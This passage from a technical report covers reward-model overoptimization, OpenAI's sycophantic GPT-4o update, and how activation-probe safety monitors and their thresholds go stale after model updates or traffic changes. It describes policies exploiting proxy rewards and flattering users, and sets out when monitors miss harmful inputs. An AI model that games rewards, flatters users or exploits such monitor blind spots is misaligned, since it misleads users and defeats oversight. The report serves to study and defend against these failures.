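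Dropping a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step meant that no single criterion counted every time. With 8-billion-parameter policies, this left the peak scores almost unchanged but made the later decline smaller. On science questions, the stronger model's score fell by 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5. This slows overoptimization but doesn't stop it, which gives a team more time between checks.

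### Why accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide

Engineers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled pairs. Raychev and colleagues tested this practice by training two kinds of reward model at five sizes. "Answer-Only" models wrote just the verdict, and "Thinking" models reasoned first. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the Thinking models agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size. But policies trained with the Answer-Only models reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings, and their average lead across all eight was 126 points.

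Accuracy also didn't predict which version of a single reward model would train the better policy. One Thinking model reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

One reason is that the test set contains Reddit stories, whereas the reward model's job is to compare stories from a policy that keeps changing. Another is that mistakes do unequal damage. DPO adjusts the policy to reduce

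loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−β × Δ)) )

where Δ measures how much more the policy favours the chosen story over the rejected one than a fixed starting model does. Here β is a setting of DPO that controls how closely the policy stays to that model, unrelated to the β in the 2022 formulas. If the reward model picks the wrong story, the sign of Δ flips. The gradient of the loss, which determines the update, then changes by exactly β times the gradient of Δ. A mistake therefore matters more on a pair that moves the policy strongly, and mistakes that push in the same direction add up.

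Suppose two reward models are each wrong on 10% of the test pairs. One makes scattered mistakes that mostly cancel out, while the other's mistakes all favour stories with a certain stock opening. Training a policy against the second model makes that opening more common, so it appears in more of the pairs the model judges. The model's error rate on current stories then climbs well above 10%, while its accuracy on the fixed test set stays at 90%.

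A reward model also affects which pairs the policy learns from. In these experiments it judged each pair twice, with the stories in both orders, and the training software threw out pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. Two equally accurate reward models could therefore leave the policy with quite different pairs to learn from. Raychev and colleagues offer these mechanisms as possible explanations, because they could not measure from their stored data how much each contributed.

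The advantage of Answer-Only models is less certain than the failure of test accuracy. The two kinds of reward model differed in training method as well as output, and the gold evaluator was itself an Answer-Only model. When a different, larger model compared the best stories from each kind of training, it chose the Answer-Only story in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The gold evaluator also gave high ratings to rather formulaic writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated Answer-Only policy began with the same line.

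### A reward that stayed close to the truth

Overoptimization does not appear in every run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge with about 26 billion parameters, which estimated the probability that a solution's final answer was correct. They had adjusted these probabilities once, using 1,024 labelled solutions from four other models, and then left the judge unchanged.

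Mathematics problems have known answers, so the software could record whether each of the 25,600 solutions written during training was correct without showing this to the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor then computed

reward–truth gap = average reward − share of solutions that were correct

The gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for all 100 training steps. The judge's scores were slightly too low throughout, and the policy did not learn to push them too high. The policy's accuracy on a test of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as after training with the correct answers (76.9%). Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, so the judge's scores must have caused most of the gain.

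Agnihotri and Kapoor credit careful calibration. However, a second judge built on the same model had less accurate probabilities, and its gap also stayed within a narrow range, from −0.09 to −0.13. The task may matter more, because a final answer is right or wrong and a much larger model can often tell which. This gives the policy fewer ways to earn a high score for poor output than it has in creative writing. The run may also have been too short to show a decline. Gold scores in the medical and story-writing runs began to fall only after 240 and 320 steps, although a "step" covers a different amount of training in each study. The result comes from one run per reward, by a company testing its own judge.

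The same judge became too generous when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting model usually failed. It gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The judge's adjustment, made on problems of mixed difficulty, probably did not suit a set in which most solutions were wrong. Exploitation seems less likely, because the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest readjusting the judge on about a hundred labelled solutions to hard problems.

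### Retraining on fresh preferences

The direct remedy for an outdated reward model is to collect preferences on the current policy's replies and train a new reward model on them. Repeating this process is called iterated RLHF. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of doing it over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between the answers, and a new reward model was trained on those choices. The policy was then trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

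Retraining the reward model helped in every variant tested. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from its original version in every round, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds, and gains shrank after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

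Each new reward model also became less accurate during its own round, as the policy moved away from the replies in the latest training data. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide a mismatch among the highest-scoring replies, which influence training most. The mismatch between the distributions grew again in every round, and it grew fastest in the first.

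Training the new reward model on all preferences collected so far worked better than training it on only the latest preferences or on a mixture from all rounds with the total size held constant. The constant-size mixture did only slightly better than the latest preferences alone, so the advantage seems to come mainly from having more data rather than from covering older policies. Training on all the data takes more compute every round. Combining several old reward models avoids this growth but did not work as well, though with larger reward models some combinations came close by the fourth round.

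The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable option, although it discards everything the policy has learned. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though each round used a new reward model. They attribute this to the policy's replies becoming too uniform after prolonged training. Even an accurate reward model can do little to improve a policy that writes almost the same reply every time.

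As a compromise, the researchers started each round from a policy partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. This improved the average result from round to round, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover. A team that discovers its reward model is outdated may therefore also have to discard the policy trained with it.

Wolf and colleagues repeated most experiments eight times, which is more than usual for studies of this kind. However, the models were tiny, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 or 160 million in the reward models, and all the preferences came from a model rather than from people. The ranking of the methods may carry over to large systems, but the KL of 200 at which the first round collapsed probably won't.

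### How often to retrain

Two studies seem to disagree about how often to retrain. Ackermann and colleagues got better policies in their experiments when they left longer intervals between retrainings. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that periodic retraining helps more as the interval shrinks.

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model without collecting any new labels. They reuse the old pairs but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write:

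weight = (π(A) / π₀(A)) × (π(B) / π₀(B))

As in the KL formula, π stands for the current policy and π₀ for the starting model. If the policy has become twice as likely to write reply A and three times as likely to write reply B, the pair counts six times as much. With enough data, this weighting produces the reward model that best fits the current policy. In practice, a few pairs would get enormous weights, so Ackermann and colleagues raise the ratio to a small power, 0.001 in their language experiments. A pair that has become a million times as likely then counts only 1.4% more.

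On a summarization task, policies trained this way did better than those trained with a fixed reward model. In one comparison, a separate gold model scored their summaries higher than reference summaries 71.7% of the time, against 59.6% for standard training. Most of that gain may come from another part of the method, which measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one and so lets the policy move further. That change alone raised the win rate to 67.5%.

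Ackermann and colleagues varied the interval between reward model switches from about 25,000 to 100,000 training samples, and the longest interval gave the best final score. They suspect this is because each switch resets the value function, a second network that predicts how much reward to expect for a prompt. The training algorithm uses these predictions to judge whether a reply did better than expected, and they are poor until the network has relearned them. With frequent switches, the policy spends much of its training on bad predictions. The result comes from one run per interval.

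Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind collect new preferences at every refresh. They train a 9-billion-parameter model and use a larger reward model to simulate human choices. In their periodic method, the current policy gives two answers to each of 25,600 prompts, and the simulator chooses between them. The team then retrains both the reward model and the policy from scratch, using all the choices collected so far. This method is close to the variant that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. Their own online method updates both models after every 64 choices.

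| | Reweighting old labels | Periodic retraining | Online updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25,000 to 100,000 training samples | 25,600 new choices | 64 new choices |
| New labels at each refresh | None | On the latest policy's replies | On the latest policy's replies |
| Policy after a refresh | Continues | Restarts from the original model | Continues |
| Reset at a refresh | Value function and optimizer | Reward model and policy | Nothing |

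The two findings are compatible. When a refresh brings new labels, a shorter interval means more of the labels describe the current policy. Without new labels, shortening the interval adds little information but still has the drawbacks of switching. The studies also measure success differently. Asghari and colleagues measure how good a policy becomes for a given number of labels, while Ackermann and colleagues hold the labels fixed and measure the final score.

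Asghari and colleagues report periodic retraining at only one interval, so their results support short intervals less strongly than their statement suggests. All of their methods that collected new preferences during training beat the one that trained the reward model once. The best needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the one-off method achieved with 200,000. But it also selected the pairs that would be most informative to compare, so its advantage can't be attributed to the interval alone.

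Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, even though they constantly received fresh labels. They avoided the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal that raises or lowers the probability of a reply. A team that shortens its refresh interval therefore still needs to check the policy against a separate reference.

### Adjusting the reward model at every step

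Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe R2M, a method that adjusts the reward model after every training step without new human labels, in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy's network computes as it processes a reply. The hidden states change as the policy changes, so they carry information about those changes that the text of the reply may not show.

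At each step, the policy writes a group of replies to every prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy learns from the scores. The software then trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring replies to the lowest-scoring ones, using the policy's updated hidden states. It adjusts only the final scoring layer and a small component that reads the hidden states, so the update takes little enough compute to repeat at every step. Early in training, the score depends mostly on the original reward model, and the influence of the hidden states increases gradually.

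AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to compare a model's replies with those of a reference model. R2M raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter policy on this benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 26.4%, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information. Updating only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, gave a win rate of 31.8%.

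But the labels for these updates come from the reward model's own scores. If it overrates padded e-mails, the padded draft gets the highest score and becomes the preferred example in the next update. R2M also includes a term that widens the score differences within each group, which could make the reward model more confident in this mistake. The self-adjusting alarm threshold in the first section had a similar weakness, because it followed the drifting readings with no outside standard to correct it.

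Huang and colleagues report that the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. That is encouraging, but the story-writing experiments showed that such accuracy can reveal little about how useful a reward model is in training. This report classes R2M as continuous adjustment rather than recalibration because it never compares the reward model with human judgment. Its benchmark results suggest that it can keep a reward model useful for longer, but they don't justify checking the model less often.

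### The GPT-4o update that passed its checks

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained how this had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May.

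OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Users sometimes reward agreement over accuracy. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small weight can be enough to reverse a preference. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, but they show the mechanism:

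combined reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user ratings

With w = 0.1, the honest reply still scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.63. The two replies score the same at w = 0.2, and above that training favours flattery. This change comes only from how the two signals are mixed, since neither signal has drifted.

Before release, the update looked good in OpenAI's standard offline evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive reactions from users and later called that the wrong decision.

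The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If a model learns to win users' immediate approval, a test of immediate approval will favour it, whether or not its advice is good. The testers' doubts were more independent of the reward, but OpenAI had no measurement to weigh against the favourable statistics. It has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good.

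## How safety monitors go stale when models or traffic change

A monitor can lose accuracy even if nobody changes it. Many monitors take their input from inside the AI model they watch, so an update to that model changes the input. Monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, also depend on the model. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than before. A monitor can also go stale when the model stays the same but users start to send different requests.

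### How a probe works

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the prompt, such as whether it asks for something harmful. The model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe adds very little computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple probes detected attempts to bypass a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

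The simplest kind is a linear probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives its score as

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, x contains 4,096 numbers, so x is a point in 4,096-dimensional space and w gives a direction in that space. Only the point's position along that direction affects the score.

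Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that harmless prompts lie around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (2, 0), and the probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0. The average scores are then 0 and 2. An update moves the harmful prompts to (1, 1.7). They are still about 2 units from the harmless ones, so the model distinguishes the two groups as well as before, but the harmful prompts' average score has dropped to 1. A new probe with w = (0.5, 0.87) would restore the full separation.

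In this example, the direction from harmless to harmful prompts has turned by 60 degrees, and the old probe keeps half of the separation. When both groups of prompts are spread equally in all directions, the share it keeps is the cosine of the angle, so a 30-degree turn would leave 87%.

### Which updates damage probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The four kinds of probe detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among similar-sounding safe ones. Duan calls the last kind refusal probes because a model should refuse the unsafe requests.

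There were twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Three were LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Duan trained one for general instructions, one for safety and one for privacy. Three more updates merged these adapters into the model's weights, and the last, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on top of a quantized model.

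For each task, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers and compared their AUC before and after every update. Three forms of quantization were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
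| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Duan suggests that quantization does little damage because, unlike fine-tuning, it is designed to preserve the model's outputs, which also keeps the activations nearly unchanged. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage from fine-tuning comes from the new weights, not from how the software applies them.

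Privacy probes degraded most often, with AUC falling by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These shares include the quantized models, where only 16 cells across all four tasks fell that far, so at least 82% of the privacy cells for fine-tuned models must have done so. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions directly retrained how the model handles personal information, which probably contributed. Refusal probes rarely lost that much AUC even though several adapters trained the model's safety behaviour, so retraining a behaviour does not necessarily degrade its probe. The 8% figure for refusal is the least certain of the four because its test set was the smallest.

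Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells to find out whether the updates had erased the information or only moved it. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. As in the two-dimensional example, the two groups were still separable, but along a different direction.

The study is smaller than its number of cells suggests, because all the fine-tuning results in the main grid come from eight trained adapters, four per model. The merged versions reuse these adapters, and the layers and probes share them. When Duan trained the safety adapter three times with different random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, which is not negligible compared with a typical loss of 0.037. Both models are also small, and the high-stakes prompts came from artificial templates. Leaving those prompts out widened the contrast slightly, to 2.5% for quantization and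 48% to 59% for fine-tuning.

### Predicting failures and repairing them without labels

A team that runs dozens of probes benefits from knowing which ones an update is likely to damage. Duan trained statistical models to predict the loss from information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the type of update, the task, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two groups of activations. Duan compared these models with a lookup table that predicts the average loss in similar cells.

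Duan held out part of the data, trained on the rest, and used rank correlation to measure how well the predicted order of losses matched the real order. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match.

| Held out | Lookup table | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitoring task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One of the two language models | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

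The predictions are good enough to decide which probes to test first. They improve least on the lookup table when the language model is new, which is the situation most teams would be in. The larger gains for new updates may be overstated, because when Duan held out a LoRA adapter, the merged version of that adapter stayed in the training data, and the two damage probes almost identically. Duan recommends using the predictions only to set priorities and advises testing probes after every fine-tuning. A later section compares this rule with checks on fixed dates.

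Duan's repair leaves the probe alone and converts the new activations back into the old form. The team runs the same prompts through the old and the updated model, then fits a matrix A so that

A × new activations ≈ old activations

The probe then computes its score from the converted activations. In the two-dimensional example, A would turn the points back by 60 degrees. The prompts don't need labels, but the team must still have the old model or its stored activations for those prompts.

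Duan tried this on 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe did not need repair, and the conversion repaired all of the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and recovered to 0.71 would pass. The actual results were much better. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan deliberately mismatched the prompts from the two models, the conversion made the probes worse, so its success depended on real correspondences between old and new activations.

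### Why other studies find different amounts of damage

Tsatsos found almost no damage from updates much heavier than Duan's. He trained probes on four base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. He then applied each probe to two successors, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning on 800,000 examples. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Part of the turn was probably in directions that the probes ignore. A large turn is therefore a poor reason to discard a probe.

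Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also found stable rankings. In 18 comparisons of public models before and after an update, no probe's AUC changed by more than 0.006. They trained each probe on 3,200 prompts and used the layer that had worked best on the old model, whereas Duan used at most about 600 prompts and six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUC fall by as much as 0.11, so some of the fragility in Duan's results may come from probes at poorly suited layers.

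The choice of test prompts does not explain the disagreement. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, and so did Duan for the refusal probes that stayed stable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also used XSTest, but its ordinary probes lost about 0.05 to 0.10 of AUC after fine-tuning on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals. No study has varied the model, the data and the probe separately, so a team cannot yet predict from the literature how its own probe will perform.

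Bakker and Louizos proposed a type of probe that should depend less on any one model's activations. They chose several hundred fixed prompts as anchors and described every new prompt by its angles to them:

r(x) = (angle between x and anchor 1, …, angle between x and anchor k)

If an update rotated all activations together, the angles between prompts would stay the same, and a probe trained on those angles would still work. Bakker and Louizos also combined the activations from several layers before computing the angles.

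After fine-tuning, anchored probes lost 0.03 to 0.04 of AUC on a 3-billion-parameter model, while ordinary probes lost 0.08 to 0.10. On a 7-billion-parameter model, anchored probes lost at most 0.012, while ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.08. The method was designed to use angles to the anchors to cancel any rotation shared by all activations, but this may not be why it helped. The cancellation works only if the anchors' activations are recomputed with the updated model, and doing so brought no consistent benefit over keeping the old ones. Combining layers seems to matter at least as much as the anchors, since anchored probes that used a single layer lost 0.07 to 0.13 on the larger model, which is no better than ordinary probes.

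The same method can transfer a probe between unrelated models, since the list of angles has the same length whatever the model's size. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' margin over the chance AUC of 0.5, but some failed completely. Probes that predicted whether a mathematics solution would be correct scored only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. New probes trained on that model reached 0.79, so the information was present but the old probes could not detect it, as in Duan's experiments.

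### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

As with the kidney-injury models in the first section, a stable AUC doesn't guarantee that a fixed threshold still works. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold T produces

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − mean) / standard deviation)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. Suppose an update adds 1.3 to every score, harmful prompts included. The ranking and the AUC are unchanged, but the monitor now flags 15% of harmless prompts.

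Shire and Kim found similar numbers in a real case. They set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the base version of Mistral-7B, an open model, then used the same threshold on the chat version. The false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%, because most scores had moved up.

A later update to the chat version had the opposite effect. Recall fell from 74% to 37% and false alarms fell by about 95%, but AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Neither failure would have met Duan's criteria for a stale probe, which are an AUC drop of 0.05 or a final AUC below 0.70.

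The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. These proportions are uncertain. Shire and Kim chose the first nine comparisons without a fixed rule, and eight of them showed a change this large. They selected the other nine by a rule set in advance, and only three of those did. The two groups also differed in the type of update and the format of the prompts. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters.

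The amount of fine-tuning poorly predicted how much the monitors degraded. When Shire and Kim trained adapters for Mistral-7B on safety examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst layer reached 21 times its target after 25 training steps and 10 times after 100. An adapter trained on general instructions raised it to at most 1.6 times the target after the same numbers of steps. Each result comes from one training run, but a team should not assume that a brief safety update is harmless to its monitors.

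The false-positive rate is easy to repair. A team stores 1,000 harmless prompts, scores them again with the updated model, and sets the threshold so that 1% exceed it. Shire and Kim tried this in nine comparisons, and the average false-positive rate returned to within 4% of its target with both stored and fresh prompts. The stored prompts need no new labels, but they must resemble the traffic that the monitor handles.

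The new threshold does not necessarily restore recall. After the first Mistral update, recall at the corrected threshold was 35%, down from 40% before the update. On a second dataset, it fell from 71% to 63%. In Duan's experiments, the median probe for harmful requests had an AUC only 0.024 lower, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. AUC can change little when recall drops this much because it averages over all thresholds, while a monitor uses only one, usually a strict one.

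Duan's repair, which converts activations back to their old form, does not solve the threshold problem either. Shire and Kim fitted the conversion matrix in two standard ways on 27 updates, including nine of their own fine-tunes, and kept the old threshold. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 with the other. A team that uses this repair should therefore recheck the threshold afterwards.

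### When the traffic changes

A threshold can also fail because new inputs differ from those used to set it. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a detector that compares an e-mail assistant's replies with stored messages and raises an alarm when the wording overlaps too much. For each of two language models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, Xiao set a threshold that produced no alarms on 192 legitimate replies. On 192 new legitimate replies from each model, the detector flagged 15 (8%) from gpt-6-luna and 69 (36%) from gpt-6.1-sol.

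If 192 independent cases produce no false alarm, the true rate is probably below 1.6%. But these replies came from only 24 request templates, so they varied much less than 192 independent cases would. The new replies came from 24 other templates, and their messages were stored in a different format. Xiao changed both at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Half of the requests also asked the assistant to quote a text or reuse a template, which makes overlap unusually common. The exact rates may not apply to ordinary e-mail, but the result shows that a calibration test with no false alarms can reveal little about requests written in another way.

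New traffic can lower recall as well. When Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the same probes on the same models caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another public collection. Input length can have an even larger effect. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research newsletter issue, reports that Google DeepMind researchers found that standard probes trained on short inputs missed 99% of harmful long ones. Their best redesigned probe, also trained without long inputs, missed 3%.

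A monitor's false-positive rate also depends on the mix of requests, as did the scores from the judge of delivery and refund questions. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. With 1% and 35% as typical values, the overall false-positive rate would rise from 1.7% to 4.4% if a much-discussed crime raised the share of alarming-sounding but harmless questions from 2% to 10%. A self-adjusting threshold, described in a later section, could bring the number of alarms back down, but it would not help the probe tell these questions from harmful ones.

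### What a review of alarms cannot show

A team that reviews only the cases its monitor flags learns how many alarms are false. It does not learn how many harmful cases the monitor missed, because

confirmed harmful cases = all harmful cases × recall

and the team knows only the left-hand side. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a month, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful conversations. With a recall of 90%, the reviewers confirm 900 of them, and if recall drops to 60%, they confirm 600. They would also confirm 600 if recall had stayed at 90% and the number of harmful conversations had fallen to 667. The team could easily mistake a failing monitor for a welcome decline in misuse.

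The number of alarms does little to reveal the drop in recall. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor raises about 100,900 alarms a month before the drop and 100,600 after it. The share of alarms that are correct can even rise as recall falls. In the Mistral update that cut recall from 74% to 37%, false alarms fell much further than correct ones. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, the share of correct alarms would have risen from 0.7% to about 6%, and reviewers would have thought the monitor had improved.

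Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations would reveal the missed cases, but they are extremely rare:

misses per conversation reviewed ≈ 0.0001 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.00004

One in 25,000 unflagged conversations is a miss, so the team must review about 75,000 of them to expect three misses, which takes 1,250 hours at one minute each. Even this sample gives only weak evidence of a drop in recall, because a monitor with 90% recall would average 0.75 misses in it. If the team investigates whenever it finds three or more misses, it will detect the drop only 58% of the time and investigate needlessly about 4% of the time.

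A set of cases already known to be harmful makes the same test far easier. If the team runs 100 of them through the monitor, it should get about 90 alarms if recall is 90% and about 60 if recall is 60%. Chance typically moves these counts by only 3 to 5, so a drop from 90 to 60 would be clear. The team can reuse the cases after every model update without relabeling them, as long as the existing labels remain valid.

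The result applies only to the kinds of harm in the set. A team that tested Tsatsos's probes on XSTest alone would have measured a recall of 90% without learning that it was below 35% on OR-Bench. The set therefore needs new examples as the traffic changes, including harmful cases the monitor missed but that surfaced elsewhere, such as in user complaints. If the team adds only cases the monitor flagged, the set will overstate recall because it will contain mostly the kinds of harm the monitor already catches.

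## How undetected bias accumulates and persists

The harm from drift depends on how fast the bias grows and how long it goes unnoticed. If the bias follows one of the simple patterns from the first section, a team can calculate how much error builds up between two checks.

### From one check to the next

Suppose a check has just brought the bias to zero, the next check comes after a time T, and the bias grows at a steady rate r in between. Then

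peak bias = r × T

average bias = r × T / 2

total error = r × T² / 2

On a graph of bias against time, the total error is the area of a triangle that is T wide and rT high. The bias of the judge from the first section grows by 0.01 points a week for 13 weeks, so it peaks at 0.13 and averages 0.065. At 400 replies a week, the judge scores 5,200 replies and awards about 338 more points in total than human graders would have.

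The damage depends on how the team uses the scores. A quarterly average comes out 0.065 too high. A comparison between a chatbot tested in week 1 and another tested in week 12 favours the later one by 0.11. If the team requires an average score of 0.75, a chatbot with a true quality of 0.70 starts to pass after five weeks and keeps passing for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter.

Halving the interval between recalibrations halves both the peak error and the average error. The yearly total also halves, because each interval accumulates a quarter as much error but there are twice as many intervals.

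Checking more often helps less against a random walk. If the bias changes each week by a random amount with standard deviation σ, then after t weeks

variance of the bias = σ² × t

With σ = 0.01, the average over the quarter is typically off by about 0.02. Halving the interval between checks halves the variance of the bias at the next check, which lowers the typical bias by only 29%.

A sudden step that is equally likely at any moment goes undetected for T/2 on average, or six and a half weeks in the example. A step of 0.13 therefore does as much damage on average as the ramp that ends at 0.13, but the damage varies far more from case to case. A step that comes the day after a check lasts almost the whole quarter. This is quite likely when a team responds to a bad check by rewriting the judge's prompt, because any error the rewrite introduces starts at the beginning of the interval.

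These figures assume that the next check detects the step. If each check has a probability p of detecting it, the average wait becomes

T/p − T/2

With p = 0.5, the wait triples to 19.5 weeks.

### A series of passed checks

A team can check an instrument regularly and still miss a large total change if it compares each version only with the one before. Say a provider updates a judge every month. The team has the old and new versions score the same stored replies, and accepts the new one if their average scores differ by less than 0.05. If each version scores the replies 0.02 higher than the last, every update passes, and after a year the average has risen by 0.24.

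Each comparison with the previous version gives a difference of about 0.02, which is within the limit, so the judge passes every time. After ten updates it scores 0.20 higher than the original, although each comparison was correct. If the team instead compares each new version with the original, the expected differences are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and the third check exceeds the limit.

Measurement noise changes this only slightly. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.01, a comparison with the previous version raises an alarm about once in 740 checks. A comparison with the original raises one 84% of the time at the third check and almost always at the fourth. Tightening the limit for successive versions is a poor substitute for comparing with the original, because a limit of 0.02 would catch this drift only half the time at each check and would also flag about one in 22 versions that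 hadn't changed.

Comparing with the original works less well when some changes are deliberate. When Netflix's writing experts revise their guidelines, the judge's scores should change, and the team needs a new baseline. Each new baseline resets the measured difference to zero. In the example, a team that replaced its baseline after every second check would never see a difference above about 0.04, so the team should record the accumulated change before each reset.

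### Chained baselines

Sometimes the original is no longer available for comparison. A provider may have retired the old judge, as Jigsaw will do with Perspective, or the stored replies may no longer resemble current ones. The team can still add up the measured differences between successive versions. This chain would reveal the change of 0.20, but the total includes the measurement error of every link. If those errors are independent,

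standard error of the chain = √(number of links) × standard error of one link

A chain of nine links, each with an independent standard error of 0.01, has a combined standard error of 0.03, three times that of one direct comparison of the same quality. The error follows a random walk even if the judge never changes. If every link has an error in the same direction, perhaps because the team uses the same unrepresentative replies each time, the total grows faster, and nine errors of 0.01 add up to 0.09.

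Educational testers have studied this problem for decades. The SAT, an American college admissions test, uses many sets of questions, called forms. Because some forms are harder than others, statisticians convert the results so that a given score means the same on every form, a procedure called equating. Each new form gets its scale from older forms, which got theirs from still older ones.

Moses (2025) explains in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that more equatings should produce more drift because random errors accumulate. He cites Modu and Stern, who found that the SAT's verbal and mathematics scales had drifted between 1963 and 1973. Dorans and Haberman (2011) warn in *Sources of Score Scale Inconsistency* that random variation can add up to substantial drift even when each equating is done under favourable conditions. Guo (2010) writes in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of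 Linear Equatings* that the accumulated error can become noticeable relative to the test's ordinary imprecision, and derives a formula that tracks it using only summary statistics from past equatings.

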